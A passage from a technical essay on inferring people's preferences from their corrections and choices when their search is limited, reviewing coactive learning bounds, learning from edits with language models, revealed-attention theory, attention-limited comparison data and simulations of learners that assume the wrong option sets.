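They also analyse a version that multiplies each update by C, so that it learns more from proposals that needed a lot of work. Its bound on average effort is 4R²‖w*‖²/(κ²T). Total effort is therefore bounded by a constant, and the expert makes only a limited number of changes however long the system runs. This is compatible with the √T lower bound on regret, because in the construction that proves that bound, the possible gains shrink as T grows and eventually become too small for an expert with a fixed κ to act on.

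In simulations, the second version did best at planning paths and at the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of points). But it did worst with four salespeople and no noise, and the ordinary perceptron beat it at ranking web pages. Goetschalckx and colleagues suspect that the first few problems, which need the most changes, change the weights too much. When they limited the expert to between 5 and 15 changes per ranking, the second version did nearly as well as the perceptron.

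But these bounds count a stalled search as a success. An expert who can't find a local improvement makes no changes, so the effort is zero, even if a completely different route would be half as long. Effort may be the right measure for a company that wants to save its planners' time, but it is a poor measure of route quality.

### Features the learner lacks

The theorem also fails if the person cares about something the learner doesn't measure. In coactive critiquing, the method in which the system sometimes asks for the reason behind a correction, Teso and colleagues work out how much this costs. Let η be the part of the correction's gain that comes from missing features. The learned weights can reflect only the rest of the gain, so η has to be added back at the end of the proof:

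average regret ≤ Σ(ξ + η)/(αT) + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T)

If a missing feature matters in every round, this loss persists like a permanent error. Once the learner gains a feature from the person's reasons, that feature stops contributing to η. In some rounds η is negative, because the correction made the missing features worse.

One test of coactive critiquing used 20 simulated people choosing points on a grid, with preferences about which of 50 rectangles the point should lie in. A learner that had all 50 features from the start reached zero median loss in 11 rounds. Coactive critiquing started with 2 features and took 41 rounds, and had asked for about 30 reasons by then, which were more or less useful. Learners limited to a random 80% of the features never reached zero median loss. On a harder task, planning trips between 10 Italian towns, coactive critiquing had collected about 20 features after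 50 rounds and performed about as well as a learner given 75.

The simulated people always found an improvement if one existed anywhere, apart from some noise in how they judged utility, and this helped the learner. Their searches didn't stall, so the experiments show that asking for reasons can fill in missing features, but not that it can help a learner when the person can't find any more improvements.

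### From weighted sums to language models

A language model doesn't score its drafts by a weighted sum of known features. Tucker and colleagues extended the theorem in 2024 to any learner that can be trained on pairs of options. The system proposes the option that its scoring function ranks highest, so every real improvement is a pair that the function ranked wrongly or, at best, as a tie. Charge the learner the difference in utility for each such pair, with a credit when the "correction" was actually worse, and call the total Δ. Then

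average regret ≤ Σξ/(αT) + Δ/(αT)

For the perceptron, Δ is at most 2R‖w*‖√T, which recovers the original theorem. There is no such formula for a neural network, and Tucker and colleagues don't expect one. They show only that the network's proposals will improve if it gets better at ranking the pairs that users produce.

Their algorithm, CoRLL, follows the perceptron's steps. The model writes one or more drafts and shows the one it scores highest. The user edits that draft, and the system stores the draft and the edited version as a comparison. It then trains the model by direct preference optimisation, a standard method that makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely, relative to a fixed copy of the original model.

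In the experiments, a second language model, trained for the task in advance, simulated the user instead of a person, and its scores served as the true utility. In the main condition, it wrote five alternatives to each draft and returned the worst one that was still an improvement. These corrections were enough to train models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, small by today's standards. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% when the training comparisons were between two of the model's own drafts. For an assistant answering general requests, the figures were 59% and 54%. The models learned even when the simulated user rewrote only the last five tokens (roughly, words) of a summary.

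In the same experiments, the user sometimes found no alternative better than the draft. The main runs skipped the update in these cases. In other runs the user returned the best alternative anyway, which produced a comparison that wrongly ranked it above the draft. By the end of training, such comparisons made up more than 35% of the data for summaries and more than 45% for the assistant. So as the model improved, the user's search found nothing better in a large share of rounds.

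Learning continued despite the wrong comparisons, and GPT-4's verdicts were almost the same with them as without them. This is encouraging, but the simulated user's failures were easier for a learner to overcome than some human ones. The simulated user wrote new alternatives at random each time, so it could find a kind of improvement for one prompt that it had missed for the previous one. A person who never thinks of restructuring a report will miss that improvement every time.

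### Three ways to learn from edits

Misra and colleagues also analysed a third way to learn from a fixed collection of edits, besides imitation and comparisons. The system trains a separate model to predict how much a user will edit each draft, then uses reinforcement learning to find drafts that need little editing. They measure all three methods by the expected amount of editing, plus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. So again, a draft counts as a success even if the user stopped editing only because they couldn't find an improvement.

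Their main assumption is about how users edit. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user turns draft y into text y′, and let π*(y | x) be the probability that the ideal model, the one with the lowest penalised cost, writes y. The balance equation is

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

One assumption is that if the ideal model is four times as likely to write one text as another, users turn the less likely text into the more likely one four times as often as they do the reverse. The other is that users always have at least a γ chance of producing the best possible text.

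Together these assumptions imply that after users edit a model's drafts, the distribution of texts is at most 1 − γ times as far from the ideal distribution as it was before. With γ = 0.1, up to 90% of the distance may remain.

The three methods then have different guarantees:

| Method | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Imitating edits | An error of up to about (1 − γ) times the original model's distance from the ideal, even with unlimited data |
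| Learning from comparisons | No such permanent error, but the data must cover the relevant texts well |
| Predicting the amount of editing | No such permanent error, but the original model must already write good texts often enough, and the editing cost must be simple to learn |

Learning from comparisons avoids the permanent error that imitation leaves. Under the balance equation, a comparison shows which of two texts needs less editing, so a model can learn to write text that needs less editing than any in the data.

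A user's search may never reach the best text. For example, a model might write the first draft, y, 60% of the time, the corrected version, ȳ, 30% of the time and the best draft, z, 10% of the time. The user turns y into ȳ with probability 0.8 and ȳ into y with probability 0.2. They leave z unchanged but never produce it from another draft. After editing, 18% of the texts are y, 72% are ȳ and 10% are z. A model that imitates these texts will write z no more often than before, however good z is and however much data the model has. The theory's γ is now 0, and the bound for imitation no longer guarantees any improvement on the original model.

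The balance equation doesn't help with z either, because the user never turns z into another draft or another draft into z. The equation holds equally well whether the ideal model writes z 1% of the time or 99%. A model trained on comparisons might still learn to favour z by generalising from ȳ being more accurate than y, as the perceptron did. But that preference would come from the model's features, and no comparison in the data would confirm it.

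I don't think the bound for comparisons holds when the user's search is limited, even though it doesn't contain γ. One step of the proof treats the pairs in the data as if the user had drawn each edit from the ideal model. Given the balance equation, this is true only of a user whose edits don't depend on the draft, which rules out someone who repairs the draft they are given. The one user that Misra and colleagues construct to show that their assumptions can hold does meet this condition, because it returns the best text with one fixed probability and each other text with another, whatever draft it is shown.

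The step can be repaired if, for every draft, users produce each text with at least a fraction r of the probability the ideal model gives it. The bound on the error then grows by a factor of 1/r. If a user never gets from some drafts to some texts, r is 0 and the bound is infinite. So the theory of learning from comparisons also requires the user's search to be able to reach every text from every draft, even though this requirement doesn't appear in the final formula.

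Misra and colleagues' results with "strong" and "weak" users only partly support the theory's contrast between imitation and comparisons. Training on both objectives at once worked much better for summaries, where it cut later editing, relative to the draft's length, from 0.95 to 0.21 with the strong user's edits and from 0.94 to 0.36 with the weak user's. For emails with the weak user, training on both barely reduced editing, while comparisons alone cut it from 0.49 to 0.34.

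No method was best everywhere, so they also kept all the trained models and let the system choose among them during 200 test rounds, based on how much editing each model's output had needed so far. This was never the best option but always came fairly close. They didn't test the method that predicts the amount of editing, because it was too hard to implement.

Their weak user also doesn't test the case where γ is 0. It picked a new selection of preferences from the full list each time, so every preference could shape some of the edits. A harder test would use someone who always overlooks the same preference.

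## Proofs of what choices alone cannot reveal

A system can make good proposals for years with the wrong weights, and more data may not correct them. Statisticians use the term "identification" for whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one explanation. When people choose after a limited search, this depends on the learner's assumptions about the search. Without any such assumptions, even a complete record of everything a person would choose is not enough to determine their preferences.

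### Any choices fit any preferences

Suppose someone orders tea from every menu that offers it. They might like tea best, or they might like it least and never notice the other drinks. In the second case, the model of bounded search says that their searched set contains only tea, so tea is the best option in it whatever their preferences.

Any choices are consistent with any utility function if the searched set on each occasion contained only the option the person chose. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, credit this point to the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Collecting more choices doesn't help identify the utility function, because the same assumption can explain each new choice.

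Corrections are a little more informative, because the learner knows that the person saw the proposal. *Choice by iterative search* (Masatlioglu and Nakajima, 2013) models choices like these as searches that each have a known starting point, such as a default or a recommended product, and can go anywhere from there. As in the bounded reading of a correction, a person who ends up with something else reveals only that they prefer it to the starting point, and a person who keeps the starting point reveals nothing.

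Masatlioglu and Nakajima prove that these comparisons, and whatever follows from them by transitivity, are all that such choices reveal. If a person replaces draft 1 with draft 2, and draft 2 with draft 3 on another day, they must prefer draft 3 to draft 1. If they then replaced draft 3 with draft 1, no fixed ranking could explain their behaviour and the model would be refuted. But every ranking consistent with the comparisons fits the choices equally well, including rankings that put a draft they have never returned at the top or bottom. So even a million corrections don't make the bounded reading of a single correction much stronger, unless the learner assumes something about features or the search.

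Satisficing has a similar problem, as Dean (2017) explains in the lecture slides *Search and Satisficing*. If the order of search can change from one choice to the next, satisficing fits any final choices, because every option could be good enough and the person could have looked first at whichever one they chose.

If a satisficer always searches the options in the same order, their choices look exactly like a maximiser's. Suppose a traveller finds three hotels acceptable, and a website always lists them as Astoria, Bristol, Carlton. The traveller takes the first one with a free room. An observer who assumes maximisation will find these choices consistent and conclude that the traveller likes the Astoria best and the Carlton least. But this ranking is just the order of the website's list, and the traveller might have liked the Carlton best. This is why Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced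 Choice Experiments*, also record the provisional choices people make before the final one, which make satisficing testable.

### What a change of menu reveals

A fairly weak assumption about search is enough to recover some preferences. Write Ȳ(S) for the options that a person considers when the menu is S. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that removing an option the person wasn't considering makes no difference to what they consider:

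if x is not in Ȳ(S), then Ȳ(S without x) = Ȳ(S)

They call a rule with this property an attention filter. The property should hold for people who are unaware of an option, because they can't react to the disappearance of something they didn't know was there. It should also hold for people who decide what to look at by weighing benefits against drawbacks, since they had already decided to ignore the removed option. It holds for someone who reads only the first page of search results, too. It fails if a crowded menu makes options harder to notice, because removing one overlooked product might then draw attention to another.

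Suppose that removing an option the person did not choose changes their choice. They must have been considering that option, since otherwise removing it would have changed nothing. Since they considered it and chose something else, they prefer what they chose to the removed option.

Here is the three-option case that Masatlioglu and colleagues use, with drinks in place of letters. The last two columns give two explanations that both fit the choices.

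| Menu | Choice | Considered, if juice > tea > coffee | Considered, if tea > coffee > juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, juice | Tea | Tea, coffee | All three |
| Tea, coffee | Tea | Both | Both |
| Coffee, juice | Coffee | Coffee | Both |
| Tea, juice | Juice | Both | Juice |

The person chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. In ordinary revealed preference, this cycle can only mean that the person is irrational. But taking coffee off the full menu changes the choice from tea to juice, so the person was considering coffee and prefers tea to it. This is true in both explanations in the table, but they rank juice differently. Juice could be first, second or last in the person's ranking without contradicting any of the choices.

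No choices from three options can refute this model. Only removals from the full menu are informative, and every comparison they produce favours the option chosen from that menu, so the comparisons can't conflict. Four options are enough for a conflict. Suppose the person also chooses coffee from tea, coffee and water, but switches to water if tea is removed. The switch implies that they prefer coffee to tea, which contradicts the earlier result.

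The method can also correct a conclusion that looks safe. In another of the paper's examples, a supermarket has two aisles that hold two products each, and a customer visits only the first. The products are granola, muesli, oats and cornflakes, and the customer prefers them in that order. The shop puts oats and cornflakes in the first aisle whenever it has them. Muesli and cornflakes can't share an aisle because their boxes are too big to fit together, and granola gets whatever space is left.

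With everything in stock, the customer buys oats. When the cornflakes sell out, muesli moves to the first aisle and the customer buys it. When the oats sell out too, granola moves up and the customer buys that. The first change shows that they prefer oats to cornflakes, and the second that they prefer muesli to oats. So they must prefer muesli to cornflakes, even though they never buy muesli while cornflakes are in stock, and they buy cornflakes when muesli and cornflakes are the only products. Cornflakes would count as better than muesli for this customer under a criterion that the economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed in 2009, which relies on such one-sided choices without modelling attention.

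This method reveals preferences only when someone's choices are inconsistent. If their choices all fit a single ranking, removing an unchosen option never changes what they choose, so the method reveals nothing. They might be considering every option or only the one they pick. A stronger assumption, such as that people always consider at least two options, would make every choice from a pair reveal a preference. But limited attention could then no longer explain the circle of drinks, since the person would have considered both drinks in each pair.

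Masatlioglu and Nakajima can infer more by assuming that what a person looks at next depends only on the best thing they have found so far. This reasonably describes someone browsing a shop that lists similar products on each page. Suppose a service recommends film A and the customer rents film C, but when film B is missing from the catalogue, the same customer stays with A even though C is still available. Then they must have found C through B, and they prefer C to B and B to A. The learner has recovered both the search path and the ranking, and has shown that the customer stayed with A when B was missing because they overlooked C.

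These results depend on someone being able to remove options and see how choices change. A film service can do this, but it is much harder with written corrections, because nobody can remove a sentence from those a writer might think of.

### Preferences and planning

So far, the person has always picked the best option they considered, or at least a good enough one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption too. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and limitations, so limited search is one kind of planner. The observer knows how the person would behave in every situation and tries to work out the reward function from this.

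Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits a person's observed behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from it. For instance, the planner could ignore the reward and behave that way regardless. As a result, whatever a system does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits all the evidence gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

Scientists face a similar problem, since countless theories fit any set of data, and they deal with it by preferring simple theories. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. No explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself, because the planner and the reward together generate that behaviour. And three absurd explanations are hardly any longer:

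- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and always fails.

A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer than these. They also point out that one can reverse both parts of the sensible explanation. In the three-draft example, someone with weights of −2 for accuracy and −1 for brevity who always returns the lowest-scoring draft among those they consider would make the same corrections as the original person. The two explanations are about equally simple, but a system that adopted the second would write the most inaccurate, long-winded summaries it could.

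The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the one-line proof. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann call these results only "semi-formal". The shortest description of human behaviour might also itself work by describing what people want and how they pursue it, in which case the sensible explanation would be only slightly longer. Even then, reversing both signs would add only a few symbols, so simplicity would give no good reason to reject the reversed person.

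Their own answer is that a learner needs assumptions about people, which they call normative assumptions, that it can't get from observing behaviour. People seem to have them already, since we often judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it. An Alignment Forum post, *Figuring out what Alice wants non human Alice*, suggests extracting the assumptions people use to interpret each other and giving them to the learner. One advantage is that the learner could then use the same assumptions to infer anyone's values, whereas learning one person's values doesn't help it infer the next person's.

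This seems promising for ordinary oversights, since nearly everyone would agree that the shopper who bought the flashy peanuts had missed the cheaper pack. It is less helpful when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Someone who has renewed the same insurance for twenty years could be loyal, lazy or unaware of the alternatives, and their friends might well disagree about which.

Bounded search is itself an assumption of this kind. It assumes that people pick the best option they consider, which rules out a person who wants the opposite of what they pursue. Without this assumption, we could not infer even that a person prefers their correction to the other options they considered.

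### Comparisons with uneven attention

A company can avoid some of these problems by showing people two options and asking which is better. Many language models learn from comparisons like these. The person doesn't need to search for anything, but the choice still may not reveal a preference, because people examine some pairs more carefully than others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that this is enough to mislead the learner.

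The usual model of such comparisons, called Bradley–Terry, is the Boltzmann formula for two options. It makes the log odds of choosing one option over the other (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) equal to the difference in their scores. Xing's model is

log odds of choosing i over j = ηᵢⱼ + βᵢⱼ × (Uᵢ − Uⱼ)

Here U is the value the person would give an option after examining everything relevant. The attention β is never negative and can differ from pair to pair, unlike the single β in the earlier Boltzmann formula. The default η covers influences that don't depend on attention to value, such as the order of the options or a familiar format.

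Two comparisons can be hard for different reasons. Suppose the essays in one pair differ in value by 0.1 and the reader gives them full attention, with β = 1. In another pair, one essay is worse by 2 because it contains an invented citation, but the problem is hard to spot, so β = 0.05. With no default, the log odds are 0.1 in both cases, and readers choose the better essay about 52.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry learner will estimate that the essays within each pair are nearly equal in quality.

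Xing proves that a set of scores can explain the comparisons exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Scores imply a zero sum because each log odds is the difference between two scores, and the scores cancel around the cycle. The comparisons pass this test if attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, but they generally fail if attention varies.

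Failing the test can lead to a wrong ranking even if most people are right about every pair. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. With one choice of scale, the numbers are:

| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Log odds | Choose the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

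The log odds around the cycle add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2 instead of zero. If the learner sees each pair equally often and fits Bradley–Terry scores anyway, it gives A a score of about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C 0. It therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B.

This happens because the fitted ranking follows each option's total wins when every pair is compared equally often. In 1,000 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 1,197 times and B about 1,282 times. B wins more because its advantage over C is easy to see, while A's much larger advantage over C is not. Without the comparisons of B with C, the learner would have correctly ranked A first. So the fitted scores depend on which pairs people are asked about, as well as on what they value.

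Passing the cycle test doesn't guarantee that the learner has identified people's preferences, either. If people habitually choose concise answers regardless of their value, and the habit works like a score, the log odds around each cycle will still add up to zero and the learner will treat conciseness as part of what people want.

A better method of fitting can't fully solve this. Xing proves that, for any utilities and any levels of attention, there are defaults that reproduce the observed choices exactly. These defaults are what remains after subtracting β × (Uᵢ − Uⱼ) from the observed log odds. Even without defaults, the learner can recover only the direction of each preference, because a larger difference in utility with less attention would produce the same choices. In the example, it could infer the correct ranking from the majorities, but not whether A is worth 2 or 200. From a 50–50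 split, it can't recover even the direction, because attention might be zero.

Low attention also makes comparisons much less informative. Suppose the learner knows β, there is no default, and the learner only has to determine which of two options is better when they differ by δ. To keep the chance of error at most 5%, it needs at least 3.24/(β²δ²) comparisons. With δ = 1, this is 4 comparisons at β = 1, 324 at β = 0.1 and 32,400 at β = 0.01. If β is zero, no number is enough. Pairs on which people split evenly because nobody noticed the difference are the least informative. Many learners nevertheless prioritize evenly split pairs, because the standard model treats them as the most informative.

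Xing looked for cycles in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The data covered 57,477 contests between 64 models. After excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, and keeping the largest connected group, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Of the weighted variation in the log odds, 4.2% was cyclic, meaning no set of scores could reproduce it. In votes simulated from the best-fitting scores, sampling noise alone made an average of 2.5% cyclic, and the probability of reaching at least 4.2% was 0.008.

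This is decent evidence that a single score per model doesn't fit the votes exactly, but the misfit is small. Using the best-fitting scores loses about 0.0034 bits per vote, or 0.0013 after allowing for noise, out of a maximum of one bit. The evidence is weaker if ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06), and the result is clearly not significant if pairs with fewer votes are also included.

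The votes can't show that attention causes the cycles, because they combine many people and prompts, and groups with different tastes can produce cycles even if each person examines everything carefully. Xing found the largest excess of cycles for coding prompts, 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, which would fit with code being hard to evaluate. But that difference could be chance (p = 0.088), and there was no excess for mathematics, where checking an answer can also be hard.

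Xing's readers have both options in front of them, unlike the customer who never saw the film. When there is no default, paying too little attention to a pair moves people's choices towards 50–50, which makes a real difference look small. Never finding an option has the opposite effect, because a learner that assumes people considered it will judge it much worse than what they chose.

The two problems also need different remedies. More time, or a note pointing to the invented citation, can help a reader who is comparing two essays. Neither will help someone who never thought of restructuring their report, however carefully they study the draft. A person making corrections can have both problems, thinking of only a few changes and then judging them carelessly.

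### People who are still learning what they like

People often find out what they like by trying things, so their early choices can be poor evidence of their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who chooses repeatedly from the same actions and learns from the rewards. A predictor sees the actions but not the rewards, and tries to infer how good each action is.

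The first proof assumes only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average reward they miss per choice by not always taking the best action shrinks towards zero as they make more choices. Regret here is the person's, rather than the system's as in the coactive learning theorems. The predictor can then find good actions by copying whatever the person did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the predictor's total loss is at most 1 more than the bound on the person's total loss.

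But the predictor can't learn how good the other actions are. Suppose someone watches a thriller every night. They may love thrillers and hate everything else, or enjoy every kind of film equally. Either way, they behave identically and have no regret. Any estimate the predictor makes will be far from the truth in at least one case, and another year of observations won't help. A service could go on recommending thrillers successfully, but if it lost the rights to them, the person's past choices wouldn't show what to offer instead.

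The predictor can do much better if the person makes the right kind of mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues next assume that the person follows the Boltzmann formula, with a known β, and that their estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. Actions with higher rewards then come up more often in a predictable way:

U(a) − U(b) ≈ (1/β) × log(frequency of a / frequency of b)

With β = 1, a person who eventually settles into watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10% values thrillers about 0.69 more than comedies and comedies about 1.10 more than documentaries. If the total error in the person's estimates grows no faster than √T over T choices, the bound on the predictor's total error grows at the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. The predictor's average error therefore approaches zero, provided no action becomes vanishingly rare.

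This success depends on people sometimes choosing things they like less, with probabilities that follow the formula. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't capture bounded rationality. Their guarantee also begins only after the person has tried every action at least once, so it doesn't cover options the person never finds. Even the weaker no-regret assumption is hard to meet when search is limited, because the person must eventually do about as well as the best available action, even if they haven't discovered it.

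### Data that could separate the explanations

A choice depends on both what a person likes and what they considered, so independent evidence about either one helps to reveal the other. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest eye tracking, brain imaging and online shops' tracking systems as evidence about what people considered, and surveys or laboratory experiments as evidence about what they like.

In the drinks example, suppose an eye tracker shows that the person considered juice on the full menu, from which they chose tea. Then they prefer tea to juice, so they must have overlooked the tea when they chose juice from a menu of tea and juice. Only the order of coffee and juice remains unknown. If a survey had instead shown that the person prefers juice to tea, the learner could conclude that they overlooked juice on the full menu.

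Response times might help with uneven attention. In an appendix, Xing reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was to the target than the other. The effect of this difference on the log odds was six times as large for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive. Pooling all the participants' answers would therefore combine comparisons with very different values of β.

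A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference alone. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore add information about the size of the difference that choices lack, though not much per choice.

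However, the experiment varied the size of the difference, not how well hidden it was. It shows that people are slower when two options are close, but not that response times can distinguish a close pair from a pair with a large, hidden difference. A reader who misses an invented citation might hesitate because the essays seem equally good, or might quickly choose the one with the better opening. To find out, someone would have to run the experiment with both kinds of pair.

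Gaze is also hard to interpret. For a given difference between the bars, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, about the same as making it one step better on the experiment's scale. Looking longer may have made people favour that bar, or they may have looked longer at the bar they were already going to choose. Judging the angle of a bar is also much simpler than judging an essay.

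None of these measurements can reveal what a person thinks of an option they have never seen. If a browsing log shows that a customer never opened a film's page, the learner should not treat the film as rejected. The service has to show the customer the film to find out whether they would have liked it better.

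## Simulations of learners that assume the wrong options

The robot that watched a shopper buy the flashy peanuts drew three false conclusions because it assumed the shopper had also noticed the cheaper pack. Freedman and colleagues call this mistake choice set misspecification, which means that the set of options the learner assumes differs from the set the person searched. It is hard to measure in real shops, where nobody knows exactly what a shopper noticed or wanted. In a simulation, the researcher decides both, so they can check how far the learner's conclusions are from the truth.

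### Reward-rational choice

The robot learns by a method that Jeon and colleagues call reward-rational choice. The method treats whatever a person does as an approximately optimal choice from a set of options, and it requires knowing what the options were and how the robot would have behaved under each. For example, a person can switch a robot off or leave it alone. Switching it off makes the robot stay where it is, so the robot can infer that the person prefers this to what it was about to do.

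Sometimes the meaning of an instruction depends mostly on the options that the person passed up. A robot could obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by never moving. But someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so, so the robot can infer that the person wants it to go somewhere. This inference works only if the person considered telling it to stay still.

The learner starts with a prior probability for each possible utility function and updates it by Bayes' rule:

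P(U | ȳ) ∝ P(U) × exp(β × U(x, ȳ)) / Σ exp(β × U(x, y′)), with the sum over every y′ in the assumed set

The fraction is the Boltzmann formula, and the assumed set of options affects it only through the sum. Each option in the sum, seen or unseen, counts against the utility functions that rank it highly.

In the three-draft example, suppose the learner has only two candidates for the person's weights on accuracy and brevity: the true pair, 2 and 1, and a false pair, 1 and 3. It gives both pairs equal prior probability, and β = 1.

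| Weights | Utility of y, ȳ and z | Chance of returning ȳ, given all three drafts | Chance of returning ȳ, given only y and ȳ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (true) | 3, 5, 8 | 4.7% | 88.1% |
| 1 and 3 (false) | 4, 5, 4 | 57.6% | 73.1% |

A learner that assumes the person saw all three drafts calculates that the correction is 12 times as likely under the wrong weights as under the right ones, so it assigns the wrong weights a probability of 92%. A learner that uses only the drafts the person actually saw assigns the right weights a probability of 55%. This probability is reasonably close to even, because people with either set of weights would usually fix the error.

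More corrections make the first learner worse. Jeon and colleagues combine several observations by multiplying their probabilities, which treats the observations as independent given the utility function. After three such corrections, the odds are about 1,800 to 1 in favour of the wrong weights. If the learner used the true searched set, the odds would be 1.7 to 1 in favour of the right weights.

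Lowering β only delays the error. At β = 0.1, the learner assigns 53% probability to the wrong weights after one correction, and the odds in their favor reach 1,800 to 1 after a little over 60 corrections.

### Five kinds of mismatch

The assumed set can be wrong in other ways. Freedman and colleagues sort the possibilities by how the assumed set overlaps with the set the person actually considered, and by whether the person considered the best option. They leave out cases where the person chooses something outside the assumed set, because the robot could then tell its assumption was wrong and fall back on a safe behaviour.

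They tested each class in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares. A robot had to travel from one corner to the opposite one, and some squares contained lava. The utility of a route depended on how much lava it crossed, how long it took and whether it reached the goal. The robot was given the weight for reaching the goal, but had to infer the other two from one route that a simulated person demonstrated.

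The researchers first collected every route that was optimal under at least one candidate pair of weights. They then randomly drew pairs of searched and assumed sets from this collection, six for each class in each grid, which gave 24 trials per class. The simulated person always demonstrated the best route in their searched set.

Regret means something slightly different here than in coactive learning. It is the utility the robot loses by using the assumed set instead of the searched set. It can be negative, because the wrong set sometimes leads to a better route by luck.

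| Class | Assumed set | Did the person consider the best route? | Robot's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the searched set | Yes | Usually too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | The searched set and more | Yes | Usually too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlaps the searched set | Yes | Usually too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | The searched set and more | No | Usually too low | 0.228 |
| B3 | Overlaps the searched set | No | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

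(There is no B1, because a set that lies inside the searched set can't contain a route the person missed.)

The median regret was zero in every class, so in a typical trial the wrong set made no difference to how well the robot did. The means reflect a minority of bad trials. In B3, a single trial had a regret of 24.7, half the class's total, so the mean of 2.059 is very imprecise. But the worst trials in A3 and B2 had regrets of only 1.2 and 1.6, and there is a good reason why regrets in B3 can be so much larger.

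This kind of learner makes its worst errors when the person's choice is the worst option in the assumed set, because the learner then concludes that the person wants the opposite of what they do want. In one example, the person considered two poor routes and demonstrated the one that crossed slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set left out the other poor route and included several routes that were shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked lava and long journeys.

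This can't happen in A3, where the person demonstrates the best route of all. It also can't happen in B2 if the person considered at least two routes that differ in value, because the assumed set then includes the worse route they rejected. Neither of these reasons applies to B3.

A learner that receives corrections can avoid this extreme case by including the proposal, which the person saw, in the assumed set. If the correction is a real improvement, it can't then be the worst option in the set. This may not help much. In the three-draft example, a learner that assumed the person chose between ȳ and z would put 94% on the wrong weights, and including the proposal only lowers this to 92%.

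### When the errors cancel out

The results for A1 and A2 are mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Swapping the searched and assumed sets in any pair from A1 gives a pair from A2. The person demonstrates the same route either way, because both sets contain the best one. The swap changes only which of the robot's two conclusions counts as correct, so the regret has the same size and the opposite sign. If each pair is as likely as its reverse, the average regret is zero.

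The theorem requires that the person would make the same choice from either set. This condition fails in the three-draft example, where the person would have returned z if they had thought of it. The theorem also requires the two kinds of error to be equally common, which seems unlikely when search is limited. A film service that assumes its customers considered the whole catalogue will often include films they missed but never leave out a film they saw there.

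Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a large assumed set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This advice is reasonable if people usually find the best option. If they often miss it, a larger assumed set will produce more cases of B2, which had positive mean regret and includes the three-draft example.

In a further simulation, on a fifth grid, the person had a more realistic reason for missing an option. They considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to finish. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so it assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. When the person demonstrated a long route that crossed some lava, the robot drew the wrong conclusions about what they wanted, with a regret of 0.666. Reaching the goal was worth 2 in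 the main experiment, so on that scale the robot lost a third of the goal's value by wrongly assuming one extra route.

### Why the three-draft learner is overconfident

In that last simulation the robot was less confident than it should have been, as it usually was in class B2. The three-draft example is also in B2, but there the learner was far too confident. It assigned 92% probability to one pair of weights, although the evidence favored the other pair, at only 55%.

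Freedman and colleagues don't explain why they found underconfidence when the assumed set was too large. One might expect overconfidence, because the learner believes that the person rejected more options than they did. A change to the example shows how underconfidence can arise. Suppose the false weights are instead 0 for accuracy and −3 for brevity, which describe someone who only wants a long draft. The learner would put 64% on the right weights if it used the two drafts that the person considered, but only 51% if it added z.

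Both kinds of person would have gained 3 by choosing z over the correction, so the failure to choose it is equally surprising under either pair of weights and masks the real evidence from the other two drafts. With the original false weights, 1 and 3, the person would have liked z less than the correction. Passing up z is then expected under the false weights and almost impossible under the true ones, so the learner becomes confident in the false weights. Whether an unseen option makes a learner too confident or too hesitant depends on which candidate weights it is comparing.

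This is also a reason not to read the averages for each class as forecasts. They depend on the grids, the candidate weights and the random sets, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets are not a realistic model of what people consider. The simulated people also never made a mistake when choosing among the options they had searched. A toy world can show that a mismatch can reverse a learner's conclusions, and why, but not how often people overlook the best option or whether the options they overlook are of the harmful kind.

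### Inferring the search and the preference together

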